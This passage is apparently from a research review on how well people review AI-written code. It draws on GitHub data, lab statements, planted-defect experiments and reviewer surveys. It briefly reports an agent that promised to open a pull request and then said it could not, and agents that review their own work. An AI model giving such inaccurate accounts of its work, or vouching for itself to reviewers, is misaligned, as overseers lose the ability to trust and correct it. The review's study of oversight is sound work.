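The share of pull requests (PRs) reviewed by people held steady for most PRs. People reviewed about 78% of those with no detected AI use in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. They reviewed 71% of PRs with detectable AI use in June 2026. Much of this gap seems to come from differences between repositories, because it disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors.

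The main exception was 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 PRs in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' PRs in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged PRs grew from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators and define them by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts rather than language models. The decline was also smaller in repositories that were active throughout, where the typical review rate for these accounts was about 40%. Even so, human review seems to decline first for PRs submitted in bulk.

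Comments became sparser in pull requests both with and without detected AI use. In reviewed pull requests with no detected AI use, people wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024 and 1.82 in June 2026. In those with detected AI use, they wrote 1.44 in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of reduced attention.

Their totals also show that human comments fell less per PR than per line. Among reviewed PRs with no detected AI use, the average size grew from about 366 changed lines to 603, while the average number of human comments fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Larger PRs account for the rest of the decline per line. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers had slightly less time for each PR and each PR contained much more code. Some of the added lines may also need little reading, since the count includes automatically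 generated files.

The group with no detected AI use probably contains a lot of AI-written code. Many tools leave no trace in the log, and regular contributors with no detected use submitted about 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024. Comparing the two groups may therefore understate how differently people treat AI-written code.

### What counts as a review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports much less human review. The researchers studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people visibly took part in 16%.

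Much of the contrast with the other studies probably comes from how each study counts reviews. Duma and colleagues treat a PR with no comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. Under a similar rule, human coverage at the company that doubled its output would be about 21% instead of 68%. Bodkin and colleagues count any formal human review of a merged PR, with or without a comment.

The 61% figure may reflect how some projects work in general, rather than a decision to exempt agents from review. In repositories where the dataset included PRs by both people and agents, 29% of the agents' PRs had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. Human participation was almost identical, at 30% and 31%.

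About 26% of human comments on the agents' PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on PRs written by people. A person can give that instruction after seeing only the test result. The remaining comments don't all show that someone read the code either, since Duma and colleagues count "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me) as human review. They tried to separate these from substantive feedback but could not draw a stable boundary.

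A longer discussion takes up more of a reviewer's time, but it doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer looked more closely at the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found more rounds of comments on AI-written code. It describes a 16-turn exchange in which an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then replied that it could not create one when the reviewer asked where it was.

That paper also measured how often code authors adopted reviewers' suggested changes. They adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. Because the agents made more than three times as many suggestions, the number adopted was nearly the same, about 14,500 from people and 14,600 from agents. But the agents also made about 73,000 suggestions that nobody adopted. Developers had to assess or ignore these, so automated review can add to the work it is meant to reduce.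 Even when automated review covers a lot of code, it may not be independent. Of the few conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, 94% involved an agent reviewing its own work.

Volunteers who maintain open-source projects can protect their time by turning work away. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Afroz and colleagues of 294 repositories, which found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% below what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Weaker submissions or less patient maintainers could explain this, and a project that turns work away may lose good newcomers.

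### Code written and software released

If people are the bottleneck, extra code should accumulate before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison with apparent non-users from the same period would have been less reliable, because many of them may use AI privately.

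Quartz (2026) and MIT Sloan reported different figures from this paper, and both sets are correct. Quartz reported 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, which is the effect of agents that work alongside a developer. MIT Sloan reported a 180% increase in coding activity, measured in commits rather than lines, and 30% more releases. Those figures are the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

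For all three generations together, the increases were:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code increased 17-fold but PRs only 2.5-fold, so most of the gap between growth in code and growth in releases arises before a reviewer sees the code. Review can help explain why releases then grew only 1.3-fold, but so can testing, deciding what users need and preparing a launch. Teams that publish on a fixed schedule can also put twice as many changes into each release without releasing more often. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much review limits releases.

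Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in general. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. This is low, so more of X is of little use without more of H. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, the output Y of a stage is

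Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Let X and H both start at 1, so that Y is 1. If H stays at 1, doubling X raises Y by only 21%, and no increase in X raises Y by more than 26%.

This ceiling applies only if a stage still needs the same human effort for each unit of output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled, partly because many changes no longer waited for a person to review them. A limit on human review can therefore either slow output or reduce the share of changes that people review, and a company under pressure to produce more has a reason to prefer reviewing less.

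Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had generally increased, but their total use in the three months after launch had not. More reviewers would not help if people don't want the new apps or can't find them.

### Inside the AI laboratories

Bodkin and colleagues collect the latest figures from the companies that build the models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave 80% in an interview, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-written share of new code at 75%. As recently as March 2026, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* cited about 30% for Google. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts merged code and Google counts new code.

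The companies have published less about how they review this code. Google says that engineers approve it. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, moving towards the fourth. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, the safeguards at the third step are automatic reviews and controls on agents' inputs, and people intervene only in exceptional cases. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff had little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

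Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. The person could approve it without understanding the code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no top AI laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce.

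Anthropic and OpenAI publish data on how often people intervene in agents' work. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely need correction or that their supervisors rarely check. Data on how often users grant an agent's requests for permission would be similarly ambiguous, since users could approve nearly everything because nearly every request is harmless or because of approval fatigue. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting requests that a careful person would refuse.

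## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Experiments with planted faults can show how many faults reviewers overlook, which company logs can't. In the trials described earlier, reviewers of human-written code and medical papers missed most of the planted faults. Newer experiments use the output of language models, or code that participants believe a model wrote.

### Silent defects from a coding agent

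In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent to help. The researchers controlled the agent's first solution to each task so that two were correct, two had a silent defect, and two had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the automatic checks before moving on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

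One task was to write a function that calculates how much each member owes. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A member who had paid a $50 charge and received a $50 refund should have a total of zero, but the function returned $50. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. To catch it, a reviewer had to think of refunds or notice the mistake in the code.

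Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They readily noticed the visible failures, which were hard to miss because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

Participants' confidence gave little warning of remaining defects. On tasks with a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the final solution met every requirement at 4.13 out of 5 on average. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. A manager who rechecked only the approvals that reviewers felt unsure about would therefore have missed most of the faulty ones.

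The success rate varied between tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one time slot. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks. The overall success rate was 39%, but it could easily have been 20% or 60% with different defects, so it is not a general estimate of how often people catch an agent's mistakes.

### Busy reviewers and irrelevant tests

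Few participants missed the defects because they did nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 cases progressed.

| Step | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

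Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, which brings the total to 28.

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never checked a risk related to the requirements. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. This leaves the choice of test to the system that made the mistake. One participant instead noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, and wrote a test for it, which the code failed.

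The remaining 14 failures came later. In five, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A tool that lists untested requirements might have helped in many of the 29 earlier failures, but it would help much less when someone has the wrong total on the screen and doesn't see that it is wrong.

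Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they searched. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect than when they didn't, about 62% compared with 43%, and may have been reading or thinking. An employer who measured the quality of oversight by counting keystrokes or messages to the agent could easily mistake worse oversight for better.

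After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The rate of extra checking, already above 90%, did not rise, but participants recognised the defect in 54% of cases instead of 31%. Feedback may have taught them to choose and interpret tests better. Practice could also explain some of the gain, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

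A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent produced a correct solution in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds more widely, reviewers of a model that rarely fails visibly will have few reminders to look for its remaining faults.

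### Complex code and AI labels

Labeling AI-written code might be an easy way to encourage closer reading. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with 385 participants. Each reviewed a code change that included a proposed revision, a specific edit made in response to a reviewer's comment. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer can accept such a revision with a single click. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI, and they took into account whether the revision was correct.

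Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically detectable effect on their decisions, and there was no clear evidence that it altered the effect of complexity. Singh and colleagues had expected complex code to increase mental effort and uncertainty, and so push people towards shortcuts such as accepting whatever suggestion was available. The result fits that explanation, although people may instead have tried just as hard but understood less. Either way, a team that counts only the changes in its queue will underestimate the problem if those changes are also becoming more complex.

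An earlier experiment did find a benefit from telling people that AI wrote the code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people, most of them students, to check and repair code from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. This group repaired 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, where 11 of 14 people had not realised that AI wrote the code. The informed participants also spent longer looking at the code and reported more effort. They also seemed to search through it more, but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

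Both results could be true because the tasks were different. Tang and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes per task and let them run and debug the programs. Every subtask contained at least one bug, so extra suspicion could help, and participants had no correct code to reject by mistake. Singh and colleagues measured a single decision to accept or reject a revision. A warning that makes people more suspicious in general may lead them to reject good revisions as well as bad ones, without making them better at telling the two apart.

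Familiarity with AI may matter too. Only eight of the 28 participants in the earlier experiment had used Copilot before. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) studied 447 Microsoft engineers, almost 98% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels stating whether the author had used AI. These labels did not change the engineers' ratings of the code or the number of comments they wrote, but a label giving the author a senior job title raised the ratings of the same code. Butler and colleagues also cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI rated people who wrote code with it as less competent. Reviewers who used AI showed almost no such bias.

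Butler and colleagues measured ratings and comments, but did not use the number of bugs found as an outcome. Like the reviewers in company records who approved code without comment, some engineers in the experiment wrote no comments even on code with planted bugs. Partway through the study, the researchers began to require at least one.

The benefit in Tang and colleagues' experiment may also have been partly luck, since a few unusually good programmers can change the average of a group of 14. In a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) consider this result alongside the two studies by Singh and Tang and call the evidence on labels mixed. However, the studies measured different outcomes. Accepting fewer changes doesn't mean catching more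 errors, and only Tang and colleagues found that people repaired more bugs when they knew where the code came from.

Labelling code as AI-generated may make reviewers spend longer on it without changing how they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. For one 25-line passage, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between points, because shorter jumps suggest closer reading. The label made no difference to the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

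Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more faults in the extra time. They cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues that linked spending longer looking at faulty code with finding more bugs, so the time may have been useful. For a team short of reviewers, though, the label takes up reviewing time without a certain benefit. It also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. When nearly every pull request carries it, as at the company that ordered a doubling of output, reviewers can't use it to pick out the few changes that deserve extra time.

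Telling reviewers what might be wrong seems more promising than telling them who wrote the code. Braz and colleagues' reviewers found far more of the planted security flaws when told to look for security problems. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most participants who missed a defect had never tested for that kind of mistake, which suggests why such instructions help.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

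Software can give such guidance automatically. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can search the web and operate a browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent produces a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

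In the first study, participants used the agent with its normal display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some doubted the agent's method but decided not to check.

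The second study compared three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The researchers used different questions for each summary, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price, and a flowchart that shows only the plan doesn't show that error.

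For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the participant to the supporting text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new interface, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

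| Result | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants rejected wrong answers about 15% faster with the new interface, but they did not reject more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The study had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it, and a real improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected.

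The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand to simulate an automatic system and based them on the agent's account of its work. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Anyone who relied on the ticks was partly relying on the agent's assessment of itself. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere in the process.

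Saving 41 seconds on each rejected answer would slightly increase review capacity. But reviewers who feel sure of a wrong answer are less likely to ask a colleague or look again, so the company could lose more from the added confidence than it gains from the speed. Before adopting such a tool, the company would need to test how many planted errors reviewers catch with it. Asking them whether they find it helpful would not be enough, since most of these participants appreciated the new features.

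### The skills that checking needs

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, better programmers caught more silent defects. Self-rated Python beginners fixed about 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the direction is plausible. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so learning to delegate to an agent does not seem to replace knowing how to program.

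This makes it more worrying that using AI impaired developers' learning in Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments. The developers' understanding and debugging skills suffered, and a reviewer needs both to think of a refund test or to see why its result is wrong. Junior developers who learn mostly through AI could therefore add to the shortage of experienced reviewers that Catalini and colleagues warn of.

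None of the experiments described here followed such learners into jobs as reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their own skill, and better programmers may differ in other ways, such as patience. The effect could also depend on how people use AI, since asking an agent to explain a function probably teaches more than accepting its code. Even so, the two findings fit together well enough that companies should not assume the next generation will become good reviewers just by reviewing AI output.

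### More outputs and less time

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people more outputs or less time than others. Participants usually had a handful of short tasks and several minutes for each. The results therefore cannot show how quickly the detection rate falls as the review load grows, and the fatigue curve in Turan's simulation remains an assumption.

Older research gives some reason to expect reviewers' attention to decline. Bainbridge cited the vigilance experiments, and Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh for the finding that people monitor automation less closely when it is reliable. But pull requests can wait, unlike a signal on a display, so a code reviewer's attention may decline more slowly or recover more easily.

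For code written by people, *First Come First Served* (2022) found that a file's position within a change can affect how well people review it. This is a small version of the load problem, because each file added to a change makes the list longer. The researchers kept the change to a moderate size because they expected more participants to drop out of a larger task. Laboratory studies of overload generally face this difficulty, since volunteers can leave but an employee with forty pull requests usually can't. Studies of real jobs, such as those on patent examiners' time limits, avoid this problem but give researchers less control.

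Interviews offer weaker evidence. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they checked less when in a hurry. One said that when really busy they might not notice that they had stopped paying attention. If that is common, overloaded reviewers may not report that their work has become worse, and their managers will have to measure its quality another way.

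Planted errors are also far more common in experiments than most real errors are at work. Four of the six solutions in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were faulty at first, as were half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. One participant in the Dissanayake experiment suspected a trap after seeing the results of the first round and checked the later tasks more thoroughly. Reviewers at work have less reason to be suspicious, so they could catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers in experiments do.

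Other differences suggest that reviewers may catch more errors at work than in experiments. Professional reviewers often know the product, can ask colleagues about it and may have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem worth much effort. The use of students is a particular concern, since 12 of Tang and colleagues' 28 participants had only just completed an introductory Java course. This weakness is common, and *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier controlled experiments on code review that used only students, one with 18 participants and another with 183.

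A company could get a better estimate by planting rare, harmless defects among its ordinary pull requests for several months and randomly varying how many each reviewer receives. It would have to remove every planted defect before release, including any that reviewers approved.

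## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment wanted more time, which company records don't show. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company where staff have ready access to AI tools. In July and August 2026 they surveyed another 2,590, who typically spent six to ten hours a week on review.

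### Harder to keep up

About 62% of respondents agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had been difficult in the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Compared with before authors used AI, 56% found it harder to keep up and 22% easier. Review also left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed.

The researchers asked people who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived whether they now saw particular problems more or less often. Between 275 and 317 people answered each question below, and anyone not covered by the percentages reported no change.

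| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request (PR) was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The PR lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
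| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across PRs | 24% | 32% |
| The author's response did not address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| The PR description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Reviewers' reports of larger PRs match the records of the company that ordered a doubling of output. An agent can write a full description of a change that the PR's author has never read, so the answers on descriptions and explanations can both be true even though they seem to conflict. The reviewer then gets more written context but less help from the author when they ask a question. One interviewee described authors who replied that the AI had done it that way and they had left it.

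The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents. They complained of repeated mistakes and of descriptions that didn't explain why the author had made a change. Newman and colleagues point out that they chose interviewees who had heavy workloads, and that some worked on old code, where AI makes more mistakes. The survey's negative results are more believable because its results were mixed. People who simply disliked AI would probably have complained about the descriptions too.

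About 71% said their reviews now focused more on high-level matters such as design and intent. That could be an improvement if automatic tools have already dealt with the details, but some interviewees changed their focus because they had no time to read everything. The survey also suggests that people now learn less from review, as 62% said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring.

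These percentages come from the 9% of invited people who gave usable answers. The researchers emailed 28,130 people, and only 6% finished the survey. Overloaded reviewers may have been less likely to reply because they were busy, or more likely to reply because they wanted to complain. If 62% of those who answered had difficulty keeping up, but only 30% of everyone else invited did, the true share would be 33%. The researchers also invited only people who had recently posted a comment on the company's development platform, so the survey probably missed many reviewers who approve changes without commenting.

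### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

About 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review, for example to understand a PR or draft comments. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had lowered it, while 68% said it made them faster and 11% said it made them slower. But none of the researchers' four measures of AI use or exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

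Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy review load leads people to use AI, rather than AI causing the difficulty. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. If reviewers with forty PRs waiting use AI and those with five do not, the AI users could all be faster than before and still be further behind than the others.

A correlation from a single survey can't rule out the opposite explanation, that AI review adds work, and some answers suggest it does. About 53% said that AI comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 28% said that AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Both explanations could be partly true.

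Faster reviews don't guarantee a smaller load. If AI cuts a review from 60 minutes to 45 while the number of PRs rises from 20 a week to 30, the weekly load grows from 20 hours to 22.5. The survey can't show whether the people who felt faster were also keeping up better, because one group of respondents answered the questions about keeping up and another answered those about AI's effects. A reviewer's impression of quality also can't show how many errors an AI reviewer catches.

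### Stricter standards for AI-written code

Reviewers also say they demand more of AI-written changes, which would make each one take longer to review. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written PRs. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written PR than a human-written one, while 28% required about the same and 11% less.

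The researchers asked matched questions about the two kinds of pull request. One was about a change in which some part is probably right but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available.

| Answer | Human-written PR | AI-written PR |
|---|---|---|
| Would block an uncertain change until someone resolves the doubt | 19% | 44% |
| Would ask for specific evidence about an uncertain change | 45% | 29% |
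| Would approve an uncertain change and note the doubt | 20% | 6% |
| Most often approves after reasoning through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Most often approves because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Would pause a review because ownership is unclear | 15% | 29% |
| Would pause a review because tests are missing or weak | 48% | 47% |

For AI-written code, respondents trusted tests less as grounds for approval and their own reasoning more. The share who would rewrite part of the code themselves to check difficult logic rose from 11% to 21%. Relying more on their own reasoning is a sensible response to silent defects, but it is probably slower, although the survey did not measure time.

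Respondents used about the same number of methods to check AI-written PRs as human-written ones, and 35% initially trusted AI-written code at least as much as human-written code.

The design may exaggerate the differences. Each question about human-written code came before its AI counterpart on the same page, and participants knew that the study compared the two. After describing their normal standard, they might have felt they should name a higher one for AI. The researchers also recruited volunteers by email and through LinkedIn, and they can't calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

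### Work that authors leave to reviewers

Rahman and colleagues use the same survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* to describe what they call reviewability debt, where a PR looks complete but its author has not explained its purpose, tested the risky parts or accepted responsibility for maintaining it. The reviewer then has to do that work or find someone who will. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers developed the idea from such answers and did not measure the time involved.

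Many respondents screen AI-written pull requests before agreeing to review them. About 67% said the code must pass its tests first, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. If the AI-written description was vague or generic, 65% said they would postpone or skip the review. Only 8% said they tried to review every pull request fairly regardless of such problems.

The remedies reviewers prefer also give more of the work back to authors. Newman and colleagues asked people which measures, other than AI review tools, they had used or seen, and which two had helped most.

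| Measure | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own PR before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team blocks PRs that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
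| The company offers training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

This ranking partly reflects which measures people had encountered. Training comes last in the table, but roughly four in five people who had encountered it put it in their top two, compared with about one in three for extra people or hours. These are opinions about what helped, and nobody tested whether any of the measures led reviewers to catch more errors.

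Among measures that use AI, respondents gave the highest rating to having authors run an AI review before they ask a person to look. This could remove simple faults with little effort, but it also risks the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues describe. About 46% of respondents already worried, at least half the time, that they had not looked closely enough after relying on AI review. The researchers found no strategy that helped with this problem.

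Some respondents in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted the required evidence to depend on the type of change. A database change, for instance, would need a plan for undoing it. Others proposed limiting how many AI-written PRs one contributor could have open, which resembles Naito's cap on submissions.

### How developers check their own agents

The developer who gives an agent its task should be the first person to check the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. The developers did much of this before the agent wrote any code. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and planned the work with the agent, often splitting the task into small pieces that were easier to check. They rarely watched the agent work and relied mainly on reviewing its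 output.

That review was hard because they had not written the code and so understood it less well. They also had to start the review again whenever they asked for a correction, since the agent might have changed something else. A change that takes three rounds of corrections can therefore need four full readings, although a company's records may show only one PR.

To save time, developers used four shortcuts:

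- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well enough to judge.

One participant released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", which a company would record as a complete human review.

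The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 adjusted their reviewing effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. With longer tasks, a quick look at the result would probably miss more.

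### Stated strictness and recorded behaviour

The developers who took passing tests as proof seem less strict than Rahman and colleagues' respondents, most of whom did not consider tests enough to approve AI-written code. But the two groups were different people in different roles, and a developer may well demand more of code written by a colleague's agent than of code written by their own.

GitHub records give some support to the respondents' claim of strictness. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that more than half of merged agent-written PRs had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written PRs. Reviewers had therefore become more careful with agent-written PRs, but only about as careful as they normally are, whereas most survey respondents claimed to be more careful than normal.

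Even this result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written PRs, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. The corresponding figure for human-written PRs was 21.5%. Agent-written PRs receive more independent review than human-written ones only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise, they receive less.

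The same paper cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written code over time and commented on less of it. The two trends can both hold if more PRs get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, the share of PRs with a written human comment also fell.

Several things could lead reviewers to act differently than they intend. A survey question describes one uncertain change, with no others waiting for review. Blocking that change has no consequences for the respondent, but at work it delays a colleague, who may press for an answer. One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review".

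Reviewers also have to feel uncertain for a policy of blocking uncertain changes to help. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were usually confident even when a silent defect remained, so they would have had little reason to block the change, even if they meant to be strict.

Survey respondents may also give the answer that sounds more reasonable. Only 13% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Yet closing pull requests aggressively was the most common countermeasure in the project policies that Hora and colleagues studied. Individuals may really be more lenient than overloaded projects, or they may not want to appear harsh.

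In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they had not reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted. Reviewers may not notice every such case. Both surveys were anonymous, so the researchers can't check the answers against the respondents' actual reviews.

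## Cases from journals, courts, patent offices and open-source projects

Journals, courts, patent offices and open-source projects have to review what outsiders send them, and several have seen steep growth in submissions. The table's figures for the preprint server arXiv come from Boboris (2026), *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and those for the AI conference NeurIPS come from Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. *Explaining the New Policies*, published by the theoretical computer science conference STOC, covers ICLR, another AI conference, and earlier years of STOC. The latest STOC count comes from STOC's public list, and Naito gives the Japanese figure.

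| Institution | Earlier count | Later count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, submissions in September | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 2.0 times |
| NeurIPS, main track | 12,343 (2023) | 21,575 (2025) | 1.7 times |
| ICLR | about 20,000 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) | 3 times |
| STOC | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | 2.1 times |
| Japan Patent Office, filings in a month | about 30,000 (November 2025) | 82,188 (December 2025) | 2.7 times |

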